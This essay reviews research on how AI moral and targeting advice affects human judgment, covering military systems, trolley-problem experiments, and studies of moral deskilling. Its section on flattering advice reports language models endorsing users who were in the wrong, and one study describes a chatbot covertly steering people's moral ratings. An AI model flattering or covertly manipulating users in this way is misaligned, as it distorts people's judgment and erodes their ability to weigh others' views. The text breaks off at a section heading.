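Military AI is meant to save time and staff. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that helps identify targets, with twenty people. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that they performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. Much of the work Maven saves is collating data, but a smaller staff also leaves fewer people who might object.

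The closest experiment on moral advice to soldiers had no such time pressure. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then considered a war in which they had to sacrifice soldiers, civilians or some of each. They could spare every civilian, with about 6 million deaths in total, spare every soldier, with about 4 million, or choose one of three compromises in between.

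Each cadet chose an option, and the assistant then advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, with almost no difference between those advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the human (10 of 21). The assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

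The cadets could see the death tolls from the start, so neither piece of advice told them anything new about the consequences. They may have followed the most recent advice. Or the first piece of advice may have drawn them away from a conviction, and the second may have given them a chance to return to it. All the advice came in the same order, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, which matters because some people change their minds when asked again.

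The cadets' explanations suggest that they deliberated. No more than 8% of responses at either stage included anything like "just following" the assistant. In the robot's group, the share who appealed to the total number of deaths fell from 49% after the first advice to 22% after the second, while the share who appealed to protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Some cadets changed their answers only partly, including one who chose a compromise because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". But people can also find reasons for an answer they have just been given, and the cadets had no colleague to challenge those reasons.

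### Who over-relies on advice about targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a factual task, identifying aircraft. Some participants had help from an AI and others from a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A brief training course could therefore make officers worse at using such a tool if it gave them confidence without teaching them its limits.

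Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers because relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification. Their later experiment with Samotin casts doubt on that, because West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Training may explain the difference, but the 236 cadets were volunteers from one course, and none had yet used such a tool in combat.

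Horowitz and Kahn did not test time pressure, because they considered it already established that people rely more on automation when short of time. Real accidents do not all fit that pattern. In 2003, Patriot missile crews whose routines favoured the automated settings were involved in two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Time pressure may make people worse at checking a system's output without always making them defer to it.

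### Lavender and Minab

The Israeli army has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search data on suspected combatants and help choose targets. How long people spent reviewing its output is disputed. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The army answered that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* calls the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and attributes how Lavender was used to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

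If that is right, the main moral decision came before any review. Commanders who accept a lower level of confidence accept that more of the people they target will be the wrong ones. An analyst could then examine each file for an hour and still approve strikes under a standard she had no part in setting. The public could not examine that standard before officials used it, as it could with Virginia's cutoff for prison.

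A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

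Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

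These accounts imply different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer with the same file might also have approved the strike. If officers ignored warnings, somebody did object, but the discussion failed because nobody with authority listened. Over-reliance on AI would be the failure that critics of AI recommendations predict. A human made the final decision, which is consistent with all three accounts.

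### Time, workload and colleagues

The length of a discussion alone explains less than one might expect. Discussions in Douglas County averaged under three minutes, and the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied often overrode their tool in hearings of less than five minutes. Grimon and Mills found larger benefits in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those cases were also harder, so the extra time may not have been the cause. Time probably matters most when people have too little of it to read the file, because they then have nothing to weigh against the recommendation.

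A heavy workload can eliminate group discussion as well as shorten it. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams have one hour for up to four reports. On busy days, the lead supervisor alone decides any reports that are left over.

Having colleagues present does not guarantee checking, since Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Those crews watched a screen together, while the child-protection teams had to give one another reasons and reach agreement, and in Douglas County they did so before seeing the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors responded more directly to a score. They ordered more foster care and services for the children it rated most at risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Closer agreement with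 a score can therefore be an improvement, though these supervisors were making a different decision from the teams, at a later stage.

Child protection and targeting differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. The teams saw a prediction, while the cadets received explicit advice. Caseworkers can look up a family's records, but an analyst may have no independent source on a target. A neighbour or teacher can report a child again if a team wrongly takes no action, whereas nobody can reverse a strike. A fairer test would use one agency. The county Haim and Vaithianathan studied could randomly assign each report to a team or a lone supervisor, with the same score and fifteen minutes, and see who was more likely to catch a wrong score.

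## When AI moral advice changes minds, do people follow the reasons or the verdict?

Unlike a child-protection score, which comes without an argument, a chatbot that answers a moral question usually gives several reasons for its verdict. A user who then changes her mind has taken advice in Hills's sense if the reasons persuaded her, and has deferred if the verdict did. Researchers can separate the two by changing the adviser, removing the reasons or replacing them with nonsense, and checking whether people still change their views as much.

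### Opposite answers to the same question

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested ChatGPT two weeks after its release in late 2022. They asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. Sometimes ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

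They kept three answers on each side and showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the six, together with a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

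The advice shifted participants' judgments in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. Its effect was almost the same whether participants read that it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser.

Most participants (80%) said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but some of them were probably wrong. When asked what they would have decided unaided, participants gave answers that leaned towards the advice they had seen. That advice was assigned at random, so the answers should have been about the same in every group. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that anyone was wrong, because the other 20% could have produced a large difference between the groups. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

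The experiment may overstate the influence of the advice, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. Some people may have skimmed the advice and later assumed it had agreed with them. Of these, only the ones whose own view happened to match the advice would have passed this check. The people who remained in the analysis would then seem to have followed the advice, even if it had influenced nobody.

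The American experiment also had no group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group in Japan. Of the 111 people in it, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley in the switch version and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger in the bridge version. Other participants read arguments written by GPT-4 and attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert in morality. The advice changed answers to the switch version but had no detectable effect on the bridge version, where the American experiment had found the stronger effect.

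Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, such as horror at pushing someone to his death. Another possible explanation is that Ikeda seems to have included answers from people who had barely read the advice, which would weaken any effect, though keeping only people who remembered the advice might exaggerate it.

ChatGPT's answers have changed since 2022. By May 2023 it reliably recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas later became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Consistent advice may be no less worrying, because it pushes all users in the same direction.

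### The same advice without its argument

The first experiment did not show whether people had changed their judgments because ChatGPT argued well. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) therefore repeated the bridge version with two of ChatGPT's earlier answers. Some participants read the whole answer, and others only the sentence that gave the verdict. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis thought it right to push the stranger.

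| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

If the arguments had persuaded people, the gap between the two columns should be smaller for advice without arguments. Instead, it grew from 43 to 54 points for ChatGPT and hardly changed for the moral adviser. None of the differences between reasoned and unreasoned advice was statistically significant.

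Participants noticed the arguments, but the arguments didn't lead more of them to follow ChatGPT's advice. Those who followed it rated its plausibility at 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it came with an argument, and at 3.49 when it didn't.

Krügel and colleagues think that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant, welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and justify their answer afterwards. In the published version, *Justification optional*, they suggest more cautiously that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

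Alternatively, the participants may not have needed the argument. The main reasons on each side are easy to see, since pushing the man saves five people but kills someone who was in no danger. A verdict given without an argument may draw a person's attention to a reason she already knew, and she would then be following that reason, not just the verdict. To rule this out, researchers would have to offer a reason that few people would think of on their own.

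### A laptop, an uncle and a hundred dollars

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants in all three studies lived in the United Kingdom and answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

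In Study 1, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish advice said that the uncle would probably see the sale as a smart financial move, while the altruistic advice said that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD.

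People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The adviser's name made no significant difference to their answers, but they rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, at about 58 versus 51 on a 100-point scale. They also trusted Shields more when the advice was altruistic.

Study 2 tested whether an adviser could lose its influence by giving nonsensical replies. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then put two questions of their own to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with special instructions, and saw its advice on another dilemma. It gave some participants helpful replies and others replies that only looked useful. When one participant in the second group asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at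 least three varieties of potted plant.

Participants rated the helpful version's advice at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the absurd version's at −33. Everyone then saw sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. The selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the earlier replies had been helpful or absurd.

This null result is fairly informative. Going by the published estimates, the earlier nonsense could have cut the advice's influence by about a fifth, but not by much more. Participants seem to have judged the answer in front of them rather than the adviser's record. After that one sensible answer, their average rating of the absurd version rose from −33 to about 1.

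In Study 3, AdviceAI first gave all 663 participants helpful replies, then selfish advice on the dilemma. One group got this advice with the reasons used in the earlier studies. A second got the advice without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the message equally long. A third got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

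The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons did not move them significantly further. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise.

Landes and colleagues suggest that people ask only whether the advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing looks obviously wrong, accept the verdict without working out whether the reasons support it. They compare this to how people use code from a chatbot, glancing over it for signs of trouble before trying it. On this reading, AdviceAI's earlier nonsense didn't matter because people were checking only the latest answer. Good reasons added little because the recommendation passed the check without them, but absurd reasons made the advice fail.

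### How well the evidence supports this reading

Study 3 leaves open the possibility that good reasons have an effect. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that advice with good reasons moved answers about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. That 3-point difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with any difference from about 1 point in favour of the bare recommendation to about 7 points in favour of the reasons. At the upper end of that range, adding reasons would have doubled the effect of the advice.

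The "good" reasons may also not have been very good. They were the selfish ones from Study 1, where participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Landes and colleagues chose the selfish side because it had produced larger changes in Study 2. Those changes may have been larger because most people started near the altruistic end of the slider and had more room to move away from it. Arguments that people rated highly might have produced a different result.

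The bare recommendation also included a reason, because its restatement of the dilemma mentioned that the laptop could sell for $300 online, which is the main reason for the selfish option. As with the bridge, participants may have seen the reason for themselves. Those who read the full reasons were more likely to say that the advice had raised points they hadn't considered and had made them rethink their answer, but they did not move significantly further than those who read the bare recommendation.

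Study 3 had no group that answered twice without advice, so nobody knows how far people's answers would have drifted without it. If a second look at the dilemma makes people 3 points more selfish, then the bare recommendation moved them only 4 points, and the absurd reasons moved them 10 points the other way. The 14-point difference between these two groups would be the same however much people drift. The study is therefore better evidence that people react to absurd reasons than of how far a bare verdict moves them.

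That reaction counts against the most pessimistic view of AI advice, that people follow the verdict and ignore everything else. If they did, they would have moved equally far in all three groups. But Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would push people in the opposite direction, so this finding especially needs to be replicated.

The size of the effects may not be typical of everyday dilemmas. Only three of the six dilemmas in Study 1 showed a clear effect of advice attributed to ChatGPT. Landes and colleagues chose two of these, the laptop and the used car, for Study 2 because they had shown that effect.

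### An experiment in which reasons mattered

In a Moscow study, unexplained advice influenced people less than reasoned advice. For *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which a unanimous group gave wrong answers and the one real participant had to decide whether to agree. The researchers gave 165 people eighteen dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window, which will knock a man off the ledge outside.

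A control group answered without advice. A second group heard a robotic voice give a verdict on each dilemma. They believed the voice was an autonomous AI, but a hidden researcher was playing recordings. A third group heard the same voice add a sentence or two of philosophy, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A fourth joined a video call with six people who worked for the researchers and all gave the same answer. On twelve of the eighteen dilemmas, the advice contradicted what people normally say. Participants answered aloud after hearing it, then filled in a private form.

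Venerina and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from the answer the advice favoured, using a five-point scale. The average distance was 1.56 in the group whose AI gave only verdicts, 1.23 in the group whose AI gave reasons, and 1.12 in the human-majority group. The difference between the two AI groups was large by the usual standards, while the group whose AI gave reasons did not differ significantly from the human-majority group.

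In the human group condition, 56% of spoken answers differed from the same people's private written answers, compared with 2.6% for the reasoning AI. People apparently went along with the human group to avoid standing out, whereas those who agreed with the reasoning AI seemed to mean it.

In interviews afterwards, people who heard only verdicts dismissed the AI as a "soulless machine" or supposed that it needed more training. One participant who heard reasons had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position, and seems to have been persuaded by that reason. Another in the same group assumed that the AI had every moral norm loaded into it and couldn't deviate from them, which sounds more like deferring to an authority.

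An argument can persuade by showing someone why an answer is right, or by making the adviser sound like an expert whose verdict is worth accepting. So even if reasoned advice has more influence than a bare verdict, that doesn't prove people follow the reasons.

The Moscow experiment was also small, with only about 40 people in each group that heard advice. Venerina and colleagues did not compare the group that heard only verdicts with the control group on the main measure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verdict alone had any influence. They also describe the unusual advice as deontological (based on duties rather than results) but conclude that the AI's reasoning made people more utilitarian, so it is unclear which way judgments moved.

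### Why the results might differ

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is how strange the advice was. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is selfish, but a recommendation to do it wouldn't suggest that the adviser was broken. The Moscow verdicts concerned life and death, and most went against what people normally think. If people check only whether advice seems good enough, they might reject such a verdict on its own but accept it when a sentence of philosophy is added. In that case, the two experiments would support the same theory.

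This explanation doesn't easily fit the results from the bridge version of the trolley problem. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, yet a bare recommendation to push him was as persuasive as a reasoned one. But those participants heard only one surprising verdict, which may have made them reconsider, whereas people in Moscow heard twelve, which may have convinced them that the AI was faulty. The absurd version of AdviceAI regained its influence by giving an answer that looked sensible, which the Moscow AI rarely had a chance to do.

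Reasons may also become more useful when the dilemmas resemble one another. A principle such as minimising harm applies both to a man on a window ledge and to a drowning swimmer, so a participant who accepted it early on could use it for the rest of the session, whereas a bare verdict about the first case would not help with the second. Applying the principle this way would count as following reasons in the full sense by Hills's test of understanding. If participants did this, the difference between the two AI groups should have grown during the session, but Venerina and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell whether it did.

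The setting could matter too, because people in Moscow said their answers aloud to researchers, and someone who expects to defend an unusual answer may be more willing to give it after hearing an argument for it. A robotic voice that only states a verdict may also seem more mechanical than a few lines of text on a screen. Finally, the AI that gave reasons spoke for longer. Landes and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation by padding the bare recommendation, but Venerina and colleagues did not.

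### Distrust that offers little protection

People seem about as ready to accept moral advice from an AI as from a human. Wolff reached this conclusion in a dissertation with four studies, and Tossell and colleagues reached it with military cadets. In Wolff's studies, people were much less likely to stick to their first choice when the advice opposed it, though chatbots that flatter their users may seldom give such advice. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds, but they may have called it helpful because it changed their minds.

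People are much less favourable when researchers ask what they think of such advice. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people and found that they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants also distrusted advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, and they expected AI to give it. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human adviser.

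People trust AI advice less than human advice, yet it influences them at least as much. This may be because trust has several parts. In an experiment that compared human and AI experts on ethical decisions, participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but less capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. Someone might think that a chatbot has no conscience and still expect it to find the better answer.

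The questions also measure different things. A person who says she distrusts AI advisers is describing her general view of them, and she can still be influenced by a particular piece of advice. In Study 3, participants largely denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answers. They may have been sincere, like the Americans who thought ChatGPT hadn't affected them.

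Distrust may affect whether people seek AI moral advice more than how they respond to it. The experiments gave advice to everyone, including people who would never have asked a chatbot for it. Outside the laboratory, the most distrustful people can avoid the advice's influence by not asking, and Landes and colleagues accept that artificial moral advisers may struggle to attract users for this reason. But distrustful people lose this protection when an employer or a court shows them advice they didn't ask for.

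Telling users that advice comes from an AI is therefore a weak safeguard. After their first experiment, Krügel and colleagues concluded that transparency is not enough and proposed teaching people about the limits of chatbots, for example by encouraging people to ask them for opposing arguments. In their follow-up, they added that people also need firm moral convictions. Neither experiment tested whether such teaching works.

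### When a judge and an AI disagree

A person with one adviser can accept its verdict and stop thinking, but she has to choose when two advisers disagree. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) put about 3,500 Japanese adults in this second position in two online experiments. Participants read about a killing and chose a point on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (a prison sentence). They read that an experienced judge and an AI trained on past cases had the same information about the defendant. The judge and the AI always made opposite recommendations.

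The cases also differed in how much the circumstances excused the defendant. In the first experiment, some participants read about a woman who had strangled a husband who regularly beat her, and others read about a woman who was fed up with her husband's chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die, or because he was unhappy about pressure to leave the house.

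The circumstances had a large effect. When nothing excused the killing, the average sentence rose from 3.43 to 5.20 in the first experiment and from 3.64 to 5.98 in the second. Which adviser had recommended prison made no significant difference. Watamura and colleagues had expected people to side with the judge when a case called for compassion, but found no sign of this.

These jurors clearly responded to the morally important facts, even with a recommendation in front of them, but the recommendations may still have influenced them. If the judge and the AI were equally persuasive, their advice would have cancelled out, and the results would look the same as if everyone had ignored both. Groups that saw only one recommendation or none would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the experiments didn't include them. Watamura and colleagues also excluded about half of the participants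 for getting details of the case wrong, so those who remained were probably unusually careful readers.

The judge and the AI in the experiment also gave no reasons. Lay judges in Japan deliberate with professional judges, so in a real trial they could ask the judge why the AI was wrong. A judge who answered well might have more influence than the one in the experiment, and the lay judges could assess an argument as well as a verdict.

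## Does moral skill fade with reliance on advice?

Almost everyone in those experiments took advice in a single session. Moral deskilling, if it happens, would probably take months or years. Someone who accepts a chatbot's verdict may still be able to reach her own without it. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people's moral reasoning, let them rely on advice for a long time, then take the advice away and test them again. They would also need a comparison group that never had the advice, because people's reasoning changes anyway.

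No known study has tested whether relying on AI moral advice weakens moral skill. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), the literature on moral deskilling, which builds on arguments like Vallor's, consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. The closest evidence comes from doctors and students who lost access to an AI, and from how people already use chatbots for moral questions.

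### Measuring moral skill

People can change their moral opinions and still reason as well as before. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot discussed an immoral act with people for about five minutes while following hidden instructions to push their rating of it up or down. A lasting shift in those ratings is worrying, but it doesn't show that people's moral skill has changed.

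The psychologist James Rest designed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s to measure reasoning rather than opinions. In one dilemma, a man's wife is dying and he can't afford the drug that might save her, so he considers stealing it. The test lists twelve considerations, such as whether the community should uphold its laws and whether the man is willing to risk jail. People rank the four they think are most important. The top choice is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1, and the main score is the share of points that go to considerations based on general moral principles. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma. The list also includes some lofty but meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive.

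Teachers usually give the test before and after an ethics course, according to the Online Ethics Center, so it would suit a study of AI advice. But the test provides a list of considerations, as a chatbot does, so a person who had stopped thinking of them herself might still recognise good ones and score as well as before. The test also ranks appeals to general principles as more advanced than appeals to law or loyalty, a ranking that not every moral theory supports.

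The test also tells people that they are facing a dilemma, so it doesn't measure whether they would notice one themselves. A judge can fail before ranking any considerations, by overlooking the fact that the young robber returned the phone. Rest treated noticing a moral problem, judging it, being motivated to do the right thing and being able to carry it out as four separate components. Researchers have found only a moderate relation between noticing and judging. Bebeau's *The defining issues test and the four component model* (2002) warns that measuring judgment alone ignores important parts of moral functioning, and points to validated methods for assessing the others.

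### Doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

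Something other than lost skill could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

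*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much closer to the conditions that moral deskilling requires. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using an AI, while using it, and after losing it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

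| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. But the experienced doctors did no better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. The trial is good evidence that deskilling isn't inevitable, but it can't rule out a moderate loss.

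Spotting an adenoma and spotting a morally important fact in a case file both depend on attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to an AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If that is right, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of careful looking rather than an ability, and might recover it quickly. Clinics can also track a doctor's detection rate and warn her when it falls. Nobody counts the mitigating facts that a judge overlooks, so a similar lapse in court could last much longer.

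### Students without their chatbot

Vallor's argument also concerns people who never acquire a skill, and the best evidence on this comes from mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest without AI. They all then took a test without AI.

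KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Students who got hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students without AI. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

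This trial is stronger than the Polish study because it assigned students at random. It suggests that new judges and social workers have more reason than experienced ones to worry about ready-made answers. But the students were learning a fixed method for a test, and they learned poorly over a few sessions rather than losing a skill they already had. Adults also bring decades of moral experience to a dilemma, while a student may be seeing a type of equation for the first time.

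Recent writing on critical thinking raises the same worry outside mathematics. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* describes a 2025 argument that generative AI can give people an illusion of competence. Someone who can always get a good moral argument from a chatbot might come to believe she could have produced it herself. A researcher called Rismanchian worries that "cognitive surrender" might be spreading from word problems to writing and science, according to an article by the education think tank FutureEd about the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. FutureEd cautions that the paper doesn't settle how much students use AI for schoolwork, or how much harm it does.

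People may still think through their moral problems, even if students often skip the thinking in their homework. A student may only want to finish, while someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister usually cares about the answer, although she may care most about hearing that she was right.

### Flattering advice

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

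Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed what they had done or criticised it. On a seven-point scale, people whose model endorsed them rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than people whose model criticised them, and were half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. When people only imagined being in a conflict, the effect on feeling in the right was one and a half to two times as large, and the effect on willingness to make amends was at least twice as large.

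The experiments had no group with a neutral adviser or no adviser, so they can't show whether the flattering model made people surer of themselves or the critical one made them less sure. It's also hard to say who judged better in the real conflicts, because no outsider had ruled on them and some participants may have been right. The results show that the models influenced people but not that people lost moral skill, since each person had only one conversation.

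Experiments with flattering AI models suggest how a loss of moral skill might begin. People learn moral skill partly from correction, which flattering replies don't provide. These replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so someone who relied on them would get less practice at considering others. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Some described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and a user who mistakes agreement for impartiality has little reason to look for a second opinion.

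### Handing over value judgments

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for moral dependence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users leave moral judgments to the AI, so its values could displace their own. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

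| Level | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, these make up about one conversation in fifty. Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 of them. The classification is approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a mild case rated as moderate counts as a success by that measure, and mild cases are three times as common as moderate ones.

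Many of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were about people in the user's life. Users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than usual, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from a change in people's habits or only in who gave ratings.

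The study found no case in the December sample where a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that was not her own. That is weak reassurance, because a user would have had to realise this and mention it in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anyone asked for more verdicts over the months or became worse at reaching her own. Frequent requests would not by themselves show a decline, since someone may ask Claude for a verdict every day and remain a good judge of character, or may ask because she was never confident in her moral judgment.

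### Could advice build moral skill?

Whether advice takes away practice depends on what people would have done without it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel might otherwise have thought it through, phoned a friend, or gone to bed angry. Compared with going to bed angry, even a mediocre conversation gives her more practice. Regular exposure to good arguments could also teach her to notice considerations she used to miss, as proponents of Socratic advisers hope.

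Moral skill seems to respond to training. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies of exercises for people who oversee AI. Participants' responses suggested that the exercises helped them connect their professional skills with moral reasoning and their own feelings. But the studies were small and didn't test AI advice.

The evidence that an AI can do the training is limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with an AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues expected the benefits of AI to last after they took it away, but found no significant lasting gain. The Turkish students who received hints solved far more practice problems but learned no more than students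 who worked alone, so hints may be better at preventing harm than at teaching.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that a critical adviser can help. Of the people who received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who received flattery. An adviser that kept bringing up the other person's side might eventually teach users to consider it unprompted, but they might also come to rely on the adviser to raise it.

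### A study that could settle the question

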